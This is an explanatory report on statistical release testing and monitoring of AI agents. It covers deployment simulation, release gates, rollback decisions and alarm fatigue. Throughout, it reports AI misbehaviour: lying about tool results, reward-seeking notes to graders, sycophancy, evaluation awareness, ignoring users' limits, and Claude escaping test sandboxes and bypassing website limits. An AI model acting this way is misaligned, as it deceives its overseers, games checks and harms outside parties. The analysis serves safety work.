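Candidate 1 was clearly better than the version before it. The gate gave candidates 10 and 11 opposite verdicts, although chance easily explains both results. Candidate 3 passed 14 more tasks than its predecessor, but the gate rejected it because it broke 28 that had worked. That can be sensible, since a user whose working task breaks gains nothing from someone else's fix. McNemar's test only detects a change in the overall rate, so a team would have to rerun the 28 tasks under both versions to find out which were really broken.

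Zhang also ran the system without the gate, on web tasks from the WebArena benchmark. The pass-to-fail rate over all the accepted versions was 14.8% without the gate and 3.1% with it. On separate test tasks, the final agent succeeded 35.0% of the time without the gate and 34.2% with it. The gate prevented breakages on the tasks it checked, which is what it selects for, but there is no sign that it raised the final agent's success rate.

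Using the same tasks for both versions makes a test more sensitive only if failures repeat. Suppose the company replays one day's 20,000 inputs under the old configuration, with 100 defects, and the new one, with 120:

| Defects under the old configuration | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All due to chance | 119 | 99 | 1.4 |
| 80 of the 100 recur on every rerun | 40 | 20 | 2.6 |
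| All recur on every rerun | 20 | 0 | 4.5 |

In the last two rows, the new configuration's 20 extra defects are repeatable faults. If all defects are due to chance, the replay is no more sensitive than comparing two separate days, which also gives a z of 1.4. The company can see which row is closest to its own case by replaying the old configuration twice and counting how many tasks change.

The company should run the old configuration in replay too, even though it already has the original runs. Replayed tools may fail more or less often than real ones, and if the company compared original runs with replayed ones, it would attribute that difference to the release.

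### Simulating a deployment before it happens

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale, as a way to forecast a model's behaviour before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
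2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and the coding agent Codex. Graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results.

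Replay should be a more natural test than an artificial task, because the model is given a real user's conversation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell real use from tests, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with close to 100% of conventional evaluations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would therefore have little opportunity to do so during replay.

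Williams and colleagues tested their search for new misbehaviour on one known case, *calculator hacking*, which GPT-5.1 had introduced. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. They found that the search would have caught this before release. When they searched GPT-5.4's real traffic, they found no new kinds of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 conversations, the search should have found any kind with a rate above about 0.003%, assuming it recognises every kind that appears at least ten times. One success with a common behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption. The search also looked only for misaligned behaviour, so it might have missed the goblins described earlier.

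### Better on direction than on exact rates

The most basic forecast for a release is whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing method, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content over three successive releases. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

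Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13. The two methods differed on five changes, and the simulation was right each time. By McNemar's test, a split that uneven would have a probability of about 6% if the methods were equally accurate, so the simulation's advantage is likely but not certain. Three of the five changes concerned extremist content, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from either model, so that method wrongly predicted no change. If smaller changes are included, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27.

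For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tested the forecast rates themselves. If a forecast of p precedes K cases in N replies, its score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simplest rival forecast was that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Some individual forecasts explain why:

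| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple, while the unchanged-rate forecast missed the increase. But the simulation's error on fabricated facts was about as large as the unchanged-rate forecast's error on lies about tools, so the two nearly cancel out in the average. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the simulation's remaining shortfall. It was 21 times as common as the simulation forecast, and a company relying on that forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear when it actually tripled.

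The simulation beat the unchanged-rate forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the unchanged-rate forecast is bound to do badly in categories that changed a lot, and nobody knows before the release which ones those will be.

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning publicly recorded in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before the release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced it with forecasts from an improved simulation. The revised forecasts were blind because the researchers had not yet looked at the results, but OpenAI could not have used them when it released the model. Neither set significantly outperformed the assumption that nothing would change.

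The errors can come from the replay environment or from a change in what users ask. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real traffic must come from the environment, since both use the same model and conversations. To isolate the change in users' requests, they then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' conversations with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's period.

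The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the one that serves real users, which they have since corrected. Across all the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which for a category with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of about 7 or 15.

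Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using these replays, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Rates that move without a new model

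Williams and colleagues also compared how much the rates varied from week to week while one model was in service with how much they changed from one model to the next. In the median category, the rate varied more within a model's time in service than between successive models. In the categories with the most movement, roughly the top quarter, it varied more between models.

This kind of variation weakened the before-and-after comparison above. If a category's rate often moves by half while a single model is in service, a rise of that size after a release is poor evidence against the new model. The company would need to compare the rise with earlier weekly changes, or run both models on the same traffic. A much larger change, such as the tripling of lies about tools, is easier to attribute to the release.

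OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in service, so the finding doesn't show that rates move when nothing changes. Some of the movement is probably also due to chance. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, so a category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would average about three cases a week, and the weekly count could easily vary from one to five. A company that records the date of every configuration change can separate these causes better than the published analysis does.

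The week-to-week changes also affect which inputs to replay. Williams and colleagues used inputs from a long period to cover more kinds of conversation, but concluded that inputs from the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replaying a coding agent's run is harder than replaying a chat, which takes little more than the text of the conversation. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk the damage the test is supposed to prevent.

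Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model produce the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI staff for which they had the complete code. The simulating model could see the original run, so it could answer a repeated command with the original result, even if that was a temporary network failure. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the right date, look up real responses to similar calls, and read from network services without changing anything.

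To test how realistic the simulated runs were, OpenAI showed another model a real and a simulated run and asked which was real. The simulated run was judged real 11.6% of the time without the additional information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. A judge can miss differences that affect how an agent behaves, so comparing misbehaviour rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, OpenAI found that the rates were "just about" within the error bars of those in real use.

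A replay is hardest to keep realistic when the new model does something the old one never tried. The original run then contains no result to copy, so the simulating model has to work out a plausible one. A new release is also most likely to cause a new kind of defect in these runs.

OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on the same internal coding work. Each model continued from the same points in earlier runs, and a monitor graded the result. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all cases were low severity. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on what it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI found these patterns by grouping the flagged runs by the user's situation and the harmful action, since engineers could not have learned what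 to fix from an overall rate.

The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models. If the comparison used all 120,000 runs, that is about 12 runs for each model. With counts this small, either model's true rate could be twice the other's. The result rules out a large rise in severe misbehaviour on this kind of work, but not a moderate one.

The GPT-6 Astra card contains a larger difference. On the 54,218 coding tasks described earlier, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra at severity 3 or above on 34 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 73. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were flagged for both models, which McNemar's test requires. But at most 107 tasks can have been flagged for only one model, so z is at least 39/√107, or about 3.8, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Flags at severity 1 or 2 also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. Despite the overall drop, flags for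 searching for credentials became more common.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulated runs were also less convincing than real ones, winning 42.6% of comparisons between the two. OpenAI repeated the analysis on tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, although a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

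Lower recall could also explain a fall in flags, because the monitor judged the models by their reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing. For lower recall to explain the whole difference between 34 and 73, the monitor would have to catch less than half as large a share of severe cases from GPT-6 Astra as from the other model. A smaller drop in recall would explain part of the difference. OpenAI could check by having the monitor grade known severe actions by each model, with and without the accompanying reasoning.

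## Deciding to ship, hold or roll back

Companies usually have to decide whether to ship, hold or roll back a release before they have complete evidence. For mild defects, the number matters, because twice as many do about twice the harm. A single run matters if it shows that the agent can do something disastrous, because the company may need to act before it knows how often that happens.

### When one run is enough

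Suppose the invented fleet's agent gets permission to delete databases and deletes a customer's live database on the first day. The company puts the harm at 50,000 units. As shown earlier, one such run in 20,000 is compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 390,000 to one in 4,200. Leaving the permission in place would therefore cause expected harm of about 2,600 units a day at the low rate and 240,000 at the high rate. If withdrawing the permission loses 200 units a day through slower work, the company should withdraw it at either rate.

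Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own.

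The rate of such incidents is still hard to state. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases, or one in 47,000. After a fourth case turned up in transcripts that this search had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million more widely chosen transcripts. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity, a rate of one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, mainly because most runs in the larger search had little chance of causing such an incident. Neither rate would have justified leaving the evaluations running with the fault in place.

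A team that orders a stop also needs to set a condition for ending it. Before restarting its internal evaluations, Anthropic installed a classifier that watches for attempts to escape the test environment. The classifier blocks such an attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to more strongly isolated environments. It restarted most of the training it had paused, but kept some high-risk training environments offline until someone could review them by hand.

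### Cases in between

Many defects call for a response short of stopping everything. Suppose the company gives a new configuration 5% of the fleet's traffic, or 1,000 runs a day, and the old rate of severe defects is 0.01%. If the rate hasn't changed, the new configuration would produce at least one severe defect on about 10% of days and two or more on about 0.5%. A sensible rule is to stop widening the rollout after one severe defect on the first day and read that run closely, and to roll back after two.

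After a near miss, such as the command described earlier that timed out before doing any harm, the company should base its decision on the harm the command could have done. It can restrict that command without holding the whole release.

A fault confined to a few projects may not need a rollback. The broken build file described earlier causes four defects a day, and engineers can fix it or keep the affected projects on the old version. But if all four affect the same customer's work every day, that customer may need the old version back the same afternoon.

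Mild defects can also be a sign of a more serious problem. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. A stray comment does almost no harm, so a threshold based on harm would never have triggered. Anthropic discarded three days of training because the notes suggested that the model was learning to please its grader. It then changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn the habit again.

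### The price of waiting

When defects are common and mild, the company can compare the costs directly. Suppose that after testing there is still a 30% chance that a release adds 20 defects a day. Each defect costs 50 units, and each day of delay costs 200 units because users are waiting for a feature. Shipping then costs 0.3 × 20 × 50 = 300 units a day on average, which is more than the 200 for waiting, so the company should hold.

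If a defect costs 20 units instead, shipping costs 120 units a day, and the company should ship. Shipping stops being the better choice above about 33 units a defect, even with the same test results.

This calculation treats each day alone. In practice, a hold lasts until further tests settle the question, and a bad release stays in service until the company notices the problem and withdraws it. Suppose the tests would take five days. If the release is sound, which has a 70% chance, holding it wastes 5 × 200 = 1,000 units, so the average waste is 700. If the release is bad, each day in service costs 20 defects but still gives users 200 units of benefit. With a cost of c per defect and L days in service, shipping is better when

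0.3 × L × (20c − 200) < 700.

The table applies this to the detection methods described earlier:

| Detection and rollback | Days in service | Cost of shipping, 50 a defect | Cost of shipping, 20 a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM after every run, instant rollback | 2.1 | 504: ship | 126: ship |
| Control chart, instant rollback | 5.2 | 1,248: hold | 312: ship |
| CUSUM after every run, two-week rollback | 16.1 | 3,864: hold | 966: hold |

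When a team can detect defects quickly and roll back easily, shipping is the better choice even if defects do considerable harm. If rollback takes two weeks, perhaps because the new version has converted users' saved data, holding is better even if defects do little harm. To make rollback easier, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends keeping a list of the exact prompts, model, tools, knowledge and policies that were released together, and restoring them as a unit. Easy rollback doesn't justify shipping when defects could be severe, because rolling back an agent doesn't restore a database it deleted.

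Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic first helps little when the rise in the failure rate is small. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% takes about 33,000 runs of the new version, and those runs will contain about 33 extra defects whether they take two days at full traffic or a month at 5%. A small rollout is much more useful against a large jump. If the rate rises to 2% and staff need four hours to respond, there will be about 50 extra defects at full traffic, compared with two or three at 5%.

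The 30% is a judgement, based for example on how often similar releases have made the agent worse, and new data should change it. Suppose the company ships and sees 120 defects on the first day. As calculated earlier, that count is 6.6 times as likely at a rate of 0.6% as at 0.5%. If those are the only two possible rates, the chance that the release is bad rises from 30% to 74%, and keeping it costs more than withdrawing it even at 20 units a defect. If the first day has 100 defects instead, the chance falls from 30% to 7%, and keeping the release is better even at 50 units a defect.

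### "Not statistically significant"

Release documents rarely give a probability that a release is worse. More often they report whether a difference was statistically significant, which is easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares a new ChatGPT model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on difficult prompts in eight categories of forbidden content. The share of acceptable replies fell in six of them. By an exact McNemar's test, two of the falls were significant. OpenAI calls the model "comparable" in the other categories, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference. Four of the falls show the problem:

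| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | yes |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | no |
| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | no |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | yes |

A fall of 5.1 percentage points for sexual content was statistically significant, but a fall of 7.7 points for hate was not, probably because the test for hate used fewer prompts.

The card's table gives no sample sizes, but the extremism scores fit a set of 53 prompts on which the old model never failed and the new one failed three times. If all the changes are in one direction, the difference is significant under the exact test only with six or more new failures. The new model could therefore have failed on five of the 53 prompts, or 9%, and still have counted as comparable to the old one. Even with three failures, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate for such prompts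 is about 14%.

OpenAI uses similar wording elsewhere in the card, reporting that "regressions" on a test of whether the model encourages emotional reliance were "not statistically significant". It adds that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies, and promises to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The online result is useful evidence, but its strength depends on the size of the experiment.

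On a test of gender stereotypes, OpenAI reports no meaningful difference between models because their confidence intervals overlap. Overlap is weak evidence that the models perform the same, because two 95% intervals of equal width can overlap until the difference reaches 2.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

A reader who takes "comparable" to mean "no worse" will have more confidence in the release of GPT-5.5 Instant than the data support. But the data don't show that releasing it was a mistake. OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, and it tested the model without the product's other safeguards, so the scores don't predict failure rates in ordinary use. The product has an additional safeguard against sexual content.

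### Ruling out a stated worsening

The stricter rule mentioned earlier is called a *non-inferiority test*. Before collecting data, the company sets a margin, the largest worsening it would accept, and the release passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies below that margin. With too little data, the interval is wide and the release fails, whereas an ordinary significance test becomes more likely to miss a regression.

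The two tests can disagree in both directions. The examples below come from the invented fleet, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points:

| Data for each version | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant rise? | Rise of 0.05 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, equal counts | −0.14 to +0.14 | no | no |
| One week, 700 and 840 defects | +0.045 to +0.155 | yes | no |
| 90 days, four more defects a day | +0.005 to +0.035 | yes | yes |
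| 250,000 runs, equal counts | −0.04 to +0.04 | no | yes |

After the one-day test, a company could report that it found no significant regression, even though the new release might be adding 28 defects a day. With the 90-day test, the company would find a real regression, but one small enough to accept.

The margin should depend on the value of the release and the cost of a defect. If a defect costs 20 units, a release worth 200 units a day breaks even at ten extra defects a day, or 0.05 percentage points. If a defect costs 50 units, it breaks even at four, or 0.02 points. The narrower margin raises the number of runs needed for each version from the 246,000 calculated earlier to about 1.5 million, which would take five months with half the traffic on each. Few companies would wait that long, so they will have to ship some releases without proof that they stay within the margin, and rely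 on rollback.

A non-inferiority test on a set of difficult prompts can require fairly few prompts. With a margin of five points, about 150 prompts would give an 80% chance of passing if the two models are equally good and give different results on 6% of prompts. The extremism result above would fail at that margin, because a failure rate of 14% remains possible.

### Two published gates

Some teams write their decision rules into software, so that every release has to pass the same gate. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant made of eight cooperating agents, which was still in internal use. Every change to the main code triggers a set of simulated conversations. The gate then promotes the build, holds it for engineers to examine, or rejects it, which Maiorano calls a rollback:

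| Measure | Promote at or above | Roll back below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | 80% | 56% |
| Context kept in research conversations | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Sources cited where needed | 80% | 56% |

The 95th percentile of response time also has to be under 15 seconds. A build has to meet every target to be promoted, and one very low score is enough to reject it.

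Over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected two. The rejections came in the first two runs, in which only 50% of the answers that needed a source cited one. The gate is quick to run, with a median time of about seven minutes.

Maiorano reports that no promoted build later led to a rollback, but the gate that promoted the builds also judged whether a rollback was needed. The system had no outside customers, so nobody could check whether the gate's decisions predicted customer complaints. In a comparison with simpler gates, dropping the rule about sources would have let both bad builds through. This result was inevitable, because a build counted as bad only if it broke a rule of the full gate, and both builds had broken only the rule about sources.

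The thresholds are also far below the system's normal performance. The last build failed 2 of 133 tests, but a build that failed 26 would still have met the target for completed tasks. Comparing each build with the previous one would have caught a much smaller decline. The published pseudocode also treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time. As written, it would have promoted none of the 38 builds, because all of their response times were below the limit.

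Maiorano compared the gate's verdicts on 60 conversations with two people's judgments, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.17 between the gate and one person, 0.00 between the gate and the other, and 0.36 between the two people. Part of the disagreement is harmless, because the gate had failed 16 of the conversations for slowness, which nobody could see from the text. But a model judging the same conversations found faults in the content of 9 of the 40 that the gate had passed, including invented product features.

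Song sets a stricter release standard for severe failures than for mild ones. A "behavior contract" lists what the agent must do, what it must never do, and when it must decline or ask a person. For rules about safety, permissions and declining, the pass^k rate must be 100%, with k between 3 and 5, so one breach in any rerun blocks the release. For ordinary quality, a rate of about 95% is enough. The release gate applies these criteria separately to each type of situation. It also limits unnecessary refusals, because otherwise an agent could pass by sending everything to a person.

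Song illustrates the idea with an agent that approves product reviews. A new prompt raises the overall pass rate on 200 cases, but the gate blocks the prompt because the agent now approves three reviews that contain personal data. Song makes clear that the numbers are invented, but they are also inconsistent. The stated overall rate rises from 91.0% to 93.5%, while the individual counts add up to 95.5%. Song also built and ran a second example, but it tests an ordinary function that treated a missing record as zero, not a language model.

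Neither paper shows that such a gate reduces failures in the field. The 100% floor can also be less strict than it sounds, because its strictness depends on the number of cases. In Song's example, 20 privacy cases with five reruns each make 100 runs, and an agent that leaked personal data in 1% of runs would have a 37% chance of passing them all. With 1,000 cases rerun five times each, an agent that leaked data in only 0.01% of runs would miss the floor about 39% of the time. The number of cases tends to grow, since Song wants every failure found in service to become a permanent test.

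### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A release gate can catch only problems that its tests measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release it.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a side-by-side comparison on live traffic) seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test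 for it.

OpenAI then went with the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

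A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because more users would only have made the favourable result more precise. People often like flattery, so the fault itself could improve a measure of whether users liked the model. OpenAI was also checking the model with the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is a fair criticism of this release, but one case can't show how much weight testers' doubts deserve in general. The testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A company could find out by recording testers' objections before every release and comparing them with what happened afterwards. The waiting period that Anthropic promised after its April 2026 postmortem would also give testers more time to turn vague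 doubts into specific ones.

OpenAI decided that problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. The prompt change is also worth copying, because it reduced the harm while the slower rollback was being prepared.

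### Anthropic cuts off live internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by Claude that it judged to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less severe than the summer's break-ins. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

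Anthropic nevertheless took the broad precaution of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The harm in any one of these cases would hardly justify stopping a product. But removing internet access from internal tests is far less disruptive than withdrawing a product, and the people at risk were outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Companies also run these tests many thousands of times, so even a small chance of a bad action in each run adds up. Under those conditions, a precaution can be worthwhile even without a reliable estimate of the rate.

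Running tests without the live web as a precaution makes them a less reliable guide to how Claude behaves on it, so customers may be the first to encounter the next workaround. Using realistic copies of websites would make the tests somewhat more reliable.

### Who decides, and what they see

In the worked decision, setting the cost of a defect at 50 or 20 units determines whether the release ships. The company should therefore set that cost before the results arrive, and the team that wants to ship shouldn't set it alone. For financial firms, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that the head of the business line score how much harm an agent could do, and that the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign the score. Song has the business owner approve the agent's intended behaviour and forbids an automatic optimiser from changing the criteria it has to meet.

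The people who decide also need the evidence presented in a way that leaves the decision to them. Suppose each version handles half the fleet's traffic for a week, and the old one has 350 defects and the new one 385. "No significant regression" and "between 5 fewer and 25 more defects a day at full traffic" are both correct descriptions, but the second gives managers a range they can compare with the value of the release.

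A useful summary would give that interval next to the agreed margin, with separate counts for each grade of severity. It would include the full record of any run that failed severely and the testers' objections in their own words. It should also state how long detection and rollback would take and which kinds of failure no test covered. If the company has simulated the deployment, the summary should include the forecast, which is better evidence of the likely direction of change than of exact rates.

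### Alarms that people stop believing

A person can make a good decision about an alarm only if alarms are rare enough to investigate. Suppose a company has 30 independent detection rules, and each raises one false alarm every 80 days. Together they produce a false alarm every two or three days, and staff may learn to close alarms without looking at them.

Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that its monitors flagged. Reviewers dismissed some flawed environments as false positives, so these stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to fatigue, but reviewers have an incentive to dismiss flags when few are correct, because if only 5% are correct, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is right 95% of the time.

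In April the company stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated each one only after fixing it. It is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make the monitors more precise. It needs to do both, because stricter dismissal rules will slow reviewers down if most flags are still wrong.

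Poor calibration can make a monitor useless. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents and found that a common way of setting the threshold flagged about 90% of the sound agents in the highest-risk group, because the sample size differed between calibration and use. When they calibrated the monitor with the same statistic it would use in service, it flagged none of the sound agents and still caught every agent that had drifted.

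Narayanan and Nagaraj also respond in two stages, so that a single reading above the threshold doesn't trigger an irreversible action. In the invented fleet, a daily alarm set at 120 defects goes off falsely about once every 36 days. Requiring two such days in a row reduces that to about once every 1,300 days, but increases the average time to detect a rise to 0.6% from two days to six. The company can avoid most of the harm from this delay by stopping the rollout from widening after the first alarm and rolling back only after the second.

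Severe defects should go to a person at once, by a separate route, because they could sit unnoticed for days in a queue of ordinary alarms. To check that reviewers are still reading carefully, the company can add a few old runs with known defects to their queue each week and count how many they catch.
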